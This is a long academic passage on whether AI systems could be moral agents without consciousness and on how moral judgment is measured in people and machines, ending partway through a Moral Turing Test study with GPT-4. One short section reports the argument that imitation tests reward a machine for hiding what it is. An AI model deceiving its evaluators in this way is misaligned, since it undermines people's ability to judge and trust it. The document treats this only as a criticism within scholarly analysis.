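Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the capacities to choose one's acts freely and to know right from wrong, which most accounts of moral agency include. Knowing right from wrong involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks that all these capacities presuppose consciousness, because only a conscious being can deliberate or understand. He adds that it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame.

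In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) applies the idea of a philosophical zombie to morality, imagining creatures that give to charity and insult people just as humans do, but feel nothing. She accepts that they could do good and harm, but denies that they would be moral agents. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She argues that reasons matter to a moral agent, and that nothing matters to a being without feelings. The "values" of an unfeeling machine would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. In her view, an agent can change course for a reason only if it can "feel the pull of reason".

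Semler discusses a narrower argument by the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno. Rodogno thinks that using the concept "morally wrong" correctly requires knowing when certain emotions are appropriate, which in turn requires having moral emotions. He gives the example of a blind woman who has a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp why some colours make people calm, because that depends on how the colours look. Similarly, a being without moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means.

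Vinit Haksar's *Moral agents* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) describes two senses of moral agency. In the more demanding sense, which Haksar associates with Immanuel Kant, a wrongdoer can deserve to suffer. If Stalin was a moral agent in this sense, it would be fair for him to suffer in hell. But even God could not send the International Monetary Fund to hell, because it has no experiences of its own and so cannot suffer. In the weaker sense, based on Hume, an agent is open to praise and blame if its conduct reflects its character. The Fund could be a moral agent in this sense, since groups can also have lasting character traits.

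Semler replies that an unconscious being could have each of four capacities that moral agency requires: intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

### Action

Semler argues that the beliefs, desires and intentions behind an intentional action need not feel like anything. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country will take her passport to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker for writing on the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting.

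One can reply that these examples all involve conscious people. In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler accepts that some mental states are unconscious but holds that it must be possible to experience them. The traveller can bring her belief about Switzerland to mind. A zombie could never experience its supposed belief, so on Leffler's view it has no belief, only a state with the same function.

Semler could ask what the possibility of experience adds, since the traveller's belief leads her to fetch her passport with or without it. The main theories of belief that Semler surveys define belief by what it represents, the behaviour it helps to interpret, or its causal role, and none includes experience in the definition. The consciousness requirement therefore seems weakest for action, though someone who rejects all these theories could still accept it.

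Dropping the consciousness requirement would not by itself make current machines agents. Semler argues in the doctoral thesis that existing AI systems cannot act intentionally because they lack mental states, whether those states are patterns of behaviour or internal representations.

### Moral concepts

For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately. This can be quite demanding, since someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A moral agent must at least be able to tell moral norms from conventional ones, for example by recognizing that hitting a classmate is a different kind of offence from wearing the wrong uniform.

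Pain is a difficult case for Semler because having the concept seems to require knowing what pain feels like. But people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when somebody else is hurt. An unconscious being could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the being to know its obligations.

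Semler replies to Rodogno that the blind woman does have the concept of red, even if her grasp of it is incomplete, as everyone's grasp of every concept is. She can learn that blue calms people, and even how the brain produces this effect.

Rodogno could answer that a blind person has to learn how to use "red" from people who can see. If nobody had ever seen colours, there would be no concept of red for her to borrow. An unfeeling machine might likewise use "wrong" correctly only because it learned the word from beings who resent being wronged. This may explain where the concept comes from, but it doesn't show that the borrower lacks it, since most people get their concept of an atom from physicists and still have the concept. The objection would be stronger if the machine's use of "wrong" broke down in cases that its teachers had never discussed.

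### Responding to moral reasons

Semler divides this capacity into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that will injure a bystander or a longer one that will injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the short route, and be able to change his route because of it. People often notice such things through their feelings, but they can also learn about them from someone else's description. Semler argues that any source will do, as long as the agent has the information. Feelings help people decide quickly, but they can mislead, as when self-interest makes it hard to do the right thing.

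Véliz would say that this leaves out caring, because Aleks takes the longer route out of concern for the bystander, whereas an unfeeling machine only gives the injury a large negative weight. Semler answers that an unconscious agent could still desire other people's well-being. Semler also points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. Someone may keep a promise because it is right, even though it makes her miserable.

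The example of the woman who miserably keeps her promise shows that moral acts need not aim at a pleasant feeling. It doesn't refute the Humean claim that some feeling has to drive the act, because she may still feel moved to keep the promise. The disagreement then depends on whether a desire has to involve feeling or is just whatever state combines with beliefs to produce action.

*Artificial Persons* offers a way to test an agent's commitment without looking for a feeling. The paper draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens must be able to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. It argues that the important difference is reliability. A citizen who obeys fair rules only while they suit him will break them when the balance of power shifts, whereas a committed citizen will keep following them. An experimenter could place an AI system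 in the majority in some votes and the minority in others, then check whether it supports fair rules in both positions.

An agent can be reliable for the wrong reason. Suppose a driver knows the speed limit and has a device in his car that stops him from exceeding it. He never speeds, but because of the device rather than out of respect for the law. *Artificial Persons* allows that a mechanism for blocking unacceptable actions could play the part that motives play in people, which makes it hard to exclude cases like this one. A better test would also check whether the system's grasp of the principle produces its behaviour. The paper suggests that researchers may be able to find evidence of this inside a model.

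### Understanding why something is wrong

Someone could respond to moral reasons by following a rulebook without understanding it. To say what understanding adds, Semler uses six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills listed in 2009. Suppose Dana promised to drive her neighbour to a hospital appointment. The neighbour turned down another lift, and Dana went to the cinema instead. Breaking the promise was wrong because the neighbour was relying on Dana, who had no good excuse. A person who understands why it was wrong can do the following:

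1. Follow this explanation when someone else gives it.
2. Explain it in their own words.
3. Conclude that Dana probably did wrong, given the facts about the neighbour's reliance and the cinema.
4. Draw the right conclusion about a similar case. For example, a babysitter agrees to come on Friday, the parents turn down another sitter, and the babysitter goes to a party.
5. Give the right explanation when told only that it was wrong of Dana to break the promise.
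6. Give the right explanation when told only that the babysitter did wrong.

This list doesn't include feelings. The fourth and sixth abilities are the most demanding, because a memorised explanation of Dana's case contains nothing about babysitters.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa objects that accounts like this one confuse understanding with being able to put it into words. Someone may know a joke was cruel without being able to say why. Sliwa thinks moral understanding is knowing right from wrong, and that emotional experience gives people a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong. But she allows that this knowledge can be gained in several ways, so her view doesn't make consciousness necessary.

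Véliz's view is harder to answer. She agrees that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but thinks moral agents need some experience of pleasure and pain to build on. Semler argues that particular experiences contribute less to understanding than they seem to. Having been sad is not enough to understand depression. People who have never been refugees can understand why a refugee's situation matters morally, and people who do not know what an octopus's suffering is like still know that it is wrong to cause it.

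However, all of these people have felt something, so the examples are compatible with Véliz's view. Semler admits this and accepts that the case for understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative. Semler therefore tries to shift the burden of proof, arguing that defenders of the requirement should explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and how a little first-hand experience of pain would help anyone understand the rest of morality.

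The second challenge is a good one. Suppose Dana promises a dying man that she will burn his diaries, but after his death she reads them instead. He never finds out or suffers from it. Knowing what pain feels like seems to do little to help someone understand why this was wrong. Véliz could reply that a promise cannot matter to a being that feels nothing, but that repeats her argument about caring and doesn't show that such a being would fail to understand why Dana's act was wrong.

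### Psychopathy and empathy

No known human moral agent lacks experience altogether, so philosophers have looked for evidence in people whose emotional responses are unusual. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that empathy is not necessary for moral agency, because autistic people lack it but can still deliberate and make moral judgments. Elisa Aaltola replied by distinguishing cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. On the account Aaltola uses, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse. Since psychopaths seem to be the ones who fail as moral agents, Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. Véliz also appeals to psychopaths, some of whom have higher IQs than most people and can discuss moral arguments. Véliz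 thinks they still cannot appreciate morality because they lack moral emotions.

Semler gives two other explanations. Psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who understand morality but choose to ignore it or lack the motivation to follow it. Or something else may keep them from being moral agents, since they also have many problems with rational self-government. Comparing psychopaths with autistic people cannot show which explanation is right, because the two groups differ in more than affective empathy. It would also help to have an agreed way to tell a bad moral agent from something that isn't a moral agent.

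Psychopaths are conscious, so even if they are not moral agents, this doesn't directly support the consciousness requirement. They know what pleasure and pain are like, which Véliz elsewhere says is enough for acting like a competent moral agent. Her argument about psychopaths seems to need something stronger, such as a requirement for sympathy or guilt. That requirement would make consciousness necessary only if these emotions have to be felt. Kennett's argument doesn't refute the consciousness requirement, because autistic people have feelings of their own and, if Aaltola is right, share other people's.

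### Companies and their members

Companies seem to be moral agents without being conscious as a group, which would mean that moral agents need not be conscious. Defenders of the consciousness requirement can deny that companies are moral agents, or say that the consciousness of a company's members is enough.

Leffler argues that companies are not "standard agents", his term for anything with a human type of psychology, because we owe standard agents a type of moral concern that we don't owe companies. For example, suppose a president has to settle a wage dispute, and siding with the workers would satisfy their desires as much as siding with the companies would satisfy theirs. If nothing else is at stake, Leffler thinks the president should obviously favour the workers. Governments may also shut down or break up a coal company for polluting and spreading misinformation about the climate, but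 nobody may kill or mutilate a person for doing the same amount of damage. Leffler thinks companies are not standard agents because they have no experiences and therefore no mental states, so they only mimic agency.

This argument gives the consciousness requirement only limited support, because its examples concern how people may treat companies, which is a question about moral patients. Semler's suggestion that something could be a moral agent without being a moral patient would explain the examples just as well. Leffler says that his argument leaves the moral agency of companies "mostly untouched", since they might have working equivalents of whatever abilities responsibility requires. Where they lack those abilities, he thinks people can still have good reasons to "bluff", blaming a company as they might blame a small child, to improve its behaviour. But if companies have no mental states,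 they cannot act for moral reasons in Semler's sense. Anyone who accepts both Leffler's explanation and Semler's account of action should therefore conclude that companies are not moral agents.

The other way to keep the requirement is to let the members' consciousness satisfy it. The philosopher Stephanie Collins holds that a company can have moral emotions that it experiences through its members. Leffler replies that hurting a company would then matter as much as hurting a person, and that it does not. A more modest view requires only that a company's moral judgments come from people who have experiences, not that the company have experiences of its own.

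Suppose the three directors who voted on the safeguard are replaced one at a time by unconscious programs that weigh the evidence and vote exactly as they would have. The company's rules, records and decisions stay the same. On the modest view, the company stops being a moral agent at some point, perhaps when the last person leaves. This will seem arbitrary to someone who thinks the company's procedures made it a moral agent, but not to someone who thinks the procedures only passed on the directors' moral judgments. So if companies are moral agents, their example counts against requiring the agent itself to be conscious. It doesn't show that moral agency could exist with no consciousness anywhere, which is why Semler doesn't rely on it.

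### Responsibility without suffering

The four capacities mostly concern acting for moral reasons, while Himma's point about pride and shame and Haksar's point about hell concern responsibility. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim. Praising or scolding the zombie to change how it feels would be pointless, but Semler sees no reason why it could not be responsible. Semler accepts that philosophers who consider emotions central to responsibility will disagree.

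Whether a moral agent must be conscious depends largely on what responsibility includes. If it includes deserving to suffer, it requires consciousness, because an unconscious being cannot suffer. If it means having to justify one's conduct, accept criticism and make amends, Haksar's example does not show that an unconscious being cannot be responsible. Disagreements about whether corporate guilt has to be felt also depend on which meaning is used.

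Some recent work avoids this choice. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI system would have ethics of its own if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu defines these capacities by what they do and leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility also requires consciousness. *Artificial Persons* argues that an AI system could qualify as a person for political purposes without being conscious, partly because a political definition should not depend on disputed theories of the mind. Someone could accept that conclusion and still think only a being with feelings can deserve blame.

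### What a test would have to detect

If moral agency requires consciousness, no behavioural test can establish moral agency without an accepted test for consciousness. A moral zombie, which lacks consciousness, would give the same answers and make the same choices as a person. *Artificial Persons* reports no sign of a scientific or philosophical consensus on consciousness, and Véliz concedes that she cannot prove that an algorithm feels nothing, just as she cannot prove that a rock feels nothing.

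If moral agency does not require consciousness, testing for it means measuring the four capacities. A tester could change what a system's actions achieve and see whether its choices change, ask it to apply the word "wrong" to unfamiliar cases, or change one morally relevant fact while keeping the others the same. To test for the abilities Hills describes, the tester could ask the system to explain cases that its training text is unlikely to contain.

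Failing such tests would count against a system on either view, because Himma and Véliz also expect a moral agent to understand moral concepts and respond to reasons. Suppose a system condemns Dana for breaking her promise, but also condemns a driver whose neighbour had cancelled the appointment and told her not to come. Repeated mistakes like this would be good evidence that the system doesn't understand why breaking promises is wrong, whether or not it feels anything.

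## Measuring moral evaluation in people

Many tests of moral judgment in machines began as tests for people, so their weaknesses in people matter for machines too. Moral evaluation is the process of judging an option or an act to be right or wrong, better or worse. Researchers can't observe this process directly, so they infer it from marks on a form, spoken explanations or measurements of blood flow in the brain. Suppose four people tick the same box, saying it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that is about to kill five others, but each has a different reason. One has weighed the five deaths against a principle about killing, another only feels sick at the thought of pushing, a third is guessing what the experimenter wants to hear, and the fourth doubts that a man's body would stop a train.

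### Questionnaires

The psychologist James Rest developed the Defining Issues Test in the 1970s. It draws on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages, from avoiding punishment, through respect for law and convention, to principles for judging the law itself. People read a story and say what the main character should do. In one story, for example, they say whether Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his wife's life. They then rate twelve considerations for importance and rank the top four, which earn four, three, two and one points. The main score is the share of points that go to principled considerations, whatever the person said the character should do. Someone who ranks principled considerations first and third gets 6 of the 10 points for that story, or 60 per cent.

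Rest took the score to show how far a person thinks in terms of principles. But it is easier to recognise a principled consideration than to come up with one, and some people may choose whatever sounds impressive. Rest included a few grand but meaningless statements to detect this. The influence of political views is harder to screen out. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked students to answer as a political radical would, and conservative students scored higher than when they answered for themselves. They could evidently recognise the principled answers, so their original scores partly reflected what they agreed with.

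The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures which kinds of moral concern people have. *Latent Profile Analysis of Moral Foundations* describes a version with 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In one part, people rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral decisions, such as whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person. In the other, they respond to statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Researchers take the score for each concern to show how much weight a person gives it. But the first part measures what people believe about their own judgments. A manager who always gives summer jobs to friends' children could sincerely rate fairness as extremely relevant without noticing the favoritism.

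### Separating two inclinations in one answer

Sacrificial dilemmas seem closer to moral evaluation, because people have to judge a case. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. Researchers label the answer that saves more lives "utilitarian" and the refusal to do harm "deontological", and count how often people give each.

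Counting a person's utilitarian answers does not show why they gave them. People with many psychopathic traits tend to give more utilitarian answers, and Gawronski and Ng (2024) point out in *Beyond Trolleyology* that this is probably because they care less than others about causing harm, not because they care more about saving lives.

*Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) separated the two inclinations with process dissociation, a method from memory research. Participants responded to two versions of each dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes one of the pairs. In one version, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and baby only by swerving into an old woman. Concern for outcomes favours swerving, but the rule against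 doing harm opposes it. In the other version, the driver would swerve into a group of children, and both inclinations oppose it.

The method assumes that the utilitarian inclination settles the answer with probability U. When it doesn't, the deontological inclination leads the person to reject the harm with probability D. If neither inclination settles the answer, the person accepts the harm. The rates at which someone calls the harm unacceptable are therefore:

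- when the inclinations agree: U + (1 − U)D
- when they conflict: (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second rate from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose someone rejects the harm in 90 per cent of the cases where the inclinations agree and 60 per cent of those where they conflict. Then U = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and D = 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86. Another person might also reject the harm in 60 per cent of the conflict cases, but in only 65 per cent of the others, which gives a U of 0.05 and a D of about 0.63. An ordinary study that used only conflict cases would give both people the same score, although the first is much more sensitive to outcomes.

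Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task at the same time lowered U but not D, while a procedure designed to increase empathy raised D but not U. In *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, Conway, Dawtry and colleagues (2024) told some participants that the person to be sacrificed was guilty of something, which lowered D but not U. These selective effects are good evidence that U and D measure different things, but they don't settle what D measures. Ludwig and colleagues report some evidence that D reflects distress at the thought of doing harm, and some that it reflects explicit moral principles. This difference matters for moral agency because only someone who uses a principle is clearly acting on a moral reason.

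### The CNI model and its critics

Process dissociation still cannot distinguish someone who follows a rule against harm from someone who just dislikes intervening. The later CNI model, which the experiments on groups also used, separates the two by adding versions of a dilemma in which a moral norm requires action. In one of Gawronski and Ng's examples, a hospital director has a patient with a contagious virus and a weak immune system. In some versions, the director can give her a drug that stops the virus from spreading but will kill her. In others, the director can take her out of quarantine for treatment that would save her but might spread the virus. Depending on the version, the virus either kills children and old people or only causes stomach cramps. The table uses invented percentages to show how the calculation works.

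| | Acting does more harm than good | Acting does more good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give her the fatal drug (a norm forbids it) | Virus causes cramps: 14% act | Virus is deadly: 44% act |
| Take her out of quarantine (a norm requires it) | Virus is deadly: 42% act | Virus causes cramps: 72% act |

Better consequences raise the rate of acting by 30 points in both rows, so C, the sensitivity to consequences, is 0.30. A norm in favour of acting raises the rate by 28 points in both columns. The model applies norms only in the 70 per cent of cases that consequences don't settle, so N, the sensitivity to norms, is 0.28/0.70 = 0.40. Neither consequences nor norms settle the remaining 42 per cent of cases. People act in 14 per cent of all cases whatever the version, which is a third of that 42 per cent. They don't act in the other two thirds, so I, the preference for inaction, is about 0.67.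 Real answers rarely fit the model exactly, so researchers look for the values that fit best.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that both methods treat moral reasoning as free of error. A person who cares only about outcomes but presses the wrong key one time in five would reject the harm in 80 per cent of the cases where the inclinations agree and 20 per cent of those where they conflict. Process dissociation would give her a U of 0.60 and a D of 0.50, although she has no deontological inclination. The CNI model would correctly give her an N of zero, but it would set C at 0.60, as if she had ignored the consequences in two cases out of five.

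Both methods also require the researcher to know which answer is utilitarian and which is deontological. Quinlan and Cohen cite a study in which five professional philosophers examined a widely used set of dilemmas and found that fewer than half involved a choice between utilitarian and deontological options. Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin make a similar criticism of the CNI dilemmas, arguing that people may not accept the researchers' view of which outcome is worse or what the norm requires. For example, someone who thinks a hospital director's first duty is to protect the public will believe a norm forbids taking the patient out of quarantine. Baron and Goodwin also argue that reluctance to cause harm by acting is part of deontological judgment, so it should not have a separate score.

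*CAN Algorithm* points out that the original set of 24 dilemmas is too small to give reliable estimates for individuals. Gawronski and Ng describe a later set of 48, and also report a study that tested people twice, a month apart. Their scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I, so a person's measured preference for inaction may not be a stable trait.

### Hypothetical and real choices

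People's answers to dilemmas also depend on what the researcher asks them. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), people tend to choose the utilitarian option more readily than they call it acceptable. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* found that adding background details made people more willing to sacrifice one person for many but didn't change how acceptable they thought the sacrifice was. What people say they would do is therefore an imperfect guide to what they think is right, and may be a poor guide to what they would actually do.

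Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with live animals. In a laboratory, 192 students were each shown a shock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually got a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation. In the laboratory, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those who read the description said they would.

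The students had earlier judged ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. Those who leaned towards utilitarian answers were more likely to say they would press the imaginary button (odds ratio 2.14). For the real button, the link was weaker and might have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.35, p = 0.41). However, students who leaned utilitarian felt less doubt and discomfort about the real decision.

The study does not establish that dilemmas predict imaginary choices better than real ones. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this but noted that the study was too small for such a test, with less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.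 The study gives fairly good evidence that people choose differently when the choice seems real, but it does not establish how well dilemmas predict real choices.

It is also unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. On average, they said they had been 55 per cent sure that no shock would come, though they said so in a debriefing that also revealed the trick. Only 12 said they had been certain, and leaving them out did not change the main results.

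Bostyn later ran a version with human volunteers, which he describes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants could let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier had only a "very modest" connection with what they did. After watching the shocks, they faced the same choice again, and many reversed their decision so that the same people would not suffer twice. Some preferred to shock the pair because two people could comfort each other. A researcher who saw only the button presses might have classified these people as deontologists, although they were thinking about fairness and loneliness.

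Researchers can't derive a simple correction for hypothetical answers from these results. In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall and colleagues also found that people were more willing to do harm when the choice was real, but in their experiment the person choosing gained money by doing harm. Making a choice real can apparently lead people to act more for the greater good in one case and more selfishly in another.

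### Explanations that people give

Researchers can ask people why they judged as they did. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes an influential experiment, never formally published, in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues tried this with students at the University of Virginia. Students judged the Heinz story, a story about cannibalism, and a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception and feel closer afterwards. The researchers also invited them to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach, and to sign a paper giving the experimenter their soul after death. They expected students to reason about Heinz but to reject the rest without being able to explain why.

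Most people said that what Julie and Mark did was wrong. When they gave a reason, such as the risk of a disabled child, the experimenter replied that it did not apply. Eventually they ran out of reasons but kept their judgment. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and concluded that intuition had produced the judgment and the reasons came afterwards.

*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* questions whether participants believed the story's claim that no harm was done. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues reported that many people who condemned the siblings did not accept that nothing bad could come of what they did. Someone who thinks the relationship will probably suffer has a reason to condemn the siblings, even if the experimenter has ruled that harm out.

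People may instead have good reasons but no practice in stating them. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* argues that people learn that taboo acts are wrong without ever discussing why. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Scottish Parliament committee that took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. Even if Haidt is right about incest, his result may not apply to subjects that people often argue about, such as whether to break a promise.

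People can also give reasons for moral judgements they didn't make. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. After people had rated the statements, the researchers used a magician's trick to reverse the meaning of two of them, so that someone who had agreed with a claim now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. They then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view.

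This doesn't show that people have no moral views, since thirty-one per cent noticed both changes and some of the others may not have cared much about the statements. But if people can defend a judgment they never made, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what led to their actual judgments. Giving a sincere but inaccurate explanation is called confabulation, and it is a problem for any test of moral understanding that relies on explanations, including tests based on Hills's list of abilities. Such a test can show that someone can connect a reason with a verdict, but not that the reason produced it.

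### Inferring a process from brain activity

Brain imaging seems to offer evidence that doesn't depend on unreliable reports. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people while they judged dilemmas. "Personal" cases like the footbridge produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion, while "impersonal" cases like the switch produced more in areas associated with working memory. Greene later developed a dual-process theory, which holds that fast emotional responses tend to produce deontological judgments and slower reasoning tends to produce utilitarian ones.

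Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain area is called reverse inference, and it is more reliable when the area is more specific to that process. Suppose an area is active in 80 per cent of emotional tasks and 60 per cent of other tasks, and half of all tasks are emotional. Seeing activity in that area raises the probability that a task is emotional from 50 to only about 57 per cent. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this is a serious problem for Greene's evidence, because the areas he relies on have several functions. Researchers now treat some of the supposedly emotional areas as part of a network that is also active when the mind wanders and that may help people keep details in mind. Quinlan and Cohen add that the 2001 scans compared kinds of dilemma and did not show that people who answered "yes" used different areas from people who answered "no".

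Behavioural evidence for the theory is also mixed. In an experiment that Quinlan and Cohen review, people gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74 per cent of cases, and people switched from a deontological answer to a utilitarian one in only 11 per cent. In another study, with over 1,400 participants, neither time pressure nor a second mental task changed how often people chose to sacrifice one person for many. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that utilitarian answers depend on slow reasoning, and they raise some doubt about Conway and Gawronski's finding that a second task lowers U.

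### Reliability and comparison across cultures

Recent research has tested whether moral questionnaires give stable results and whether they measure the same thing in different countries. *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* (2025) presents a ten-component measure of practical wisdom. When people in Britain took it again two months later, the correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.70 for emotional regulation to 0.37 for noticing that a feature of a situation is morally irrelevant. The low reliability of the latter component is a limitation because recognising what matters in a situation is central to moral agency.

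A 2026 review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, found little evidence that the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire works outside Western countries. In a study of 27 countries, the expected five-factor model did not fit the answers. Another study, comparing Iran with the United States, did not find measurement invariance. Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a concern give the same answers whichever country they live in. Without it, a higher average for loyalty in one country may reflect how people read the items rather than how much they value loyalty.

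A revised questionnaire, published in 2023, divides fairness into equality and proportionality. *The immorality of too much money* (2025) used it in 20 countries and reports how consistently people answered the items for each concern, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers often want at least 0.7. In Argentina the figure was 0.86 for care and 0.68 for purity. But people in two countries can each answer consistently and still understand the items differently, so these figures don't show that scores are comparable across countries. Researchers are still checking the new version. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (Wild, Fobi and Möhring, 2025) examined its structure with data from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) sets out a plan to test a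 German translation on about 1,200 people.

### Adults do not have to pass a test

People presume that other adults are moral agents, and drop the presumption only for a specific reason, such as severe dementia. They blame an adult for breaking a promise without first giving her the Defining Issues Test, and even the lowest possible score for principled reasoning would not excuse a corrupt judge. Psychologists designed tests of this kind to compare people whose moral agency was not in question, and none of the tests has a minimum score for being a moral agent.

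It would therefore be a mistake to use human scores as the pass mark for groups or AI systems. If the mark were the median adult score, about half of all adults would fail, yet everyone would still consider them moral agents. Passing a mark low enough for nearly every adult to pass might show very little. In process dissociation, for example, someone who answers by tossing a coin gets a D of 0.50.

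A tester could instead demand more than people can do, such as an accurate account of what caused each judgment. Many of the people in Hall's experiment would fail that test. A stricter standard could still be fair to a company or a machine, because the presumption about adults rests on much more than test scores. People have long experience of how other adults respond to reasons, make excuses and take criticism, and they know that other adults have minds much like their own. Without that background, a tester needs more evidence of the capacities that moral agency requires, rather than evidence of a resemblance to human scores. If a questionnaire can't support a comparison between Iran and the United States, it is even less able to support one between a person and a language model, even when their scores match.

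## Tests in which people judge machines and groups

People usually decide whom to blame from their impression of how someone talks and acts. Some researchers base tests on such impressions. They ask people to compare a machine's moral answers with a person's, or to rate how much of a mind a machine or a company has.

### The Moral Turing Test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test in 2000. It restricts Turing's imitation game to conversations about morality. The machine passes if judges who question both it and a person cannot identify the machine more often than chance. The test appealed partly because it avoids disputes about ethical theory. A Kantian and a utilitarian may disagree about why lying is wrong and still agree on whether a machine discusses lying as a person would.

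Allen, Varner and Zinser saw problems with their own proposal. A conversation favors those who can explain their reasons well, and some people who act well can't. They therefore considered a version in which the judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with clues to their identity removed. But a machine could fail either version by behaving better than people do. If it returned every lost wallet with all the cash inside, a judge who knew how people behave would soon identify it as the machine.

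In response, they suggested a comparative test, in which the judge decides whether the machine or the person is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't choose it significantly more often than the person. They worried that even this standard might be too low, because a machine could compare well with people overall and still occasionally do something terrible.

Both versions are also easier to pass when the experiment is small. Suppose judges can pick out a machine 60 per cent of the time, but the experiment collects only 20 guesses. The judges need 15 correct guesses to beat chance at the usual 5 per cent level, and they will get that many only about one time in eight, so the machine will usually pass.

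### Imitation or verification

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz's 2016 paper, *Against the moral Turing test*, rejected the whole approach, arguing that a test based on imitation is vulnerable to deception because a machine can do well by hiding what it is. It is odd for a test of morality to reward deception. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) mentions a similar complaint about Turing's original game, that the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest.

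Arnold and Scheutz also objected that an answer can sound right when the reasoning behind it is inadequate, and that imitation may hold a machine to a lower standard than it could reach. They proposed verification instead, which would require designers to build systems whose reasoning people can inspect and to show that this reasoning reliably leads to what the system does. For an ambulance dispatch system, checking that it weighs the callers' needs and that this weighing determines where the ambulance goes would matter much more than how well it explains the decision afterwards.

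Verification comes closer to testing whether a system acts for moral reasons, but it is much harder, since nobody can simply read a language model's reasoning from its parameters. The people checking also need a view about which reasons are good, so they face the disagreements that the Moral Turing Test was supposed to avoid.

### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of both versions. They recruited 299 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 286. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as holding someone at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

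OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student wrote the other. To make the comparison hard for GPT-4, the researchers collected answers from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course and used the highest-rated one for each act. They told GPT-4 to keep its answers short and used its first answer each time. They corrected grammatical slips in both the students' and GPT-4's answers and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", which GPT-4 used in almost every answer.

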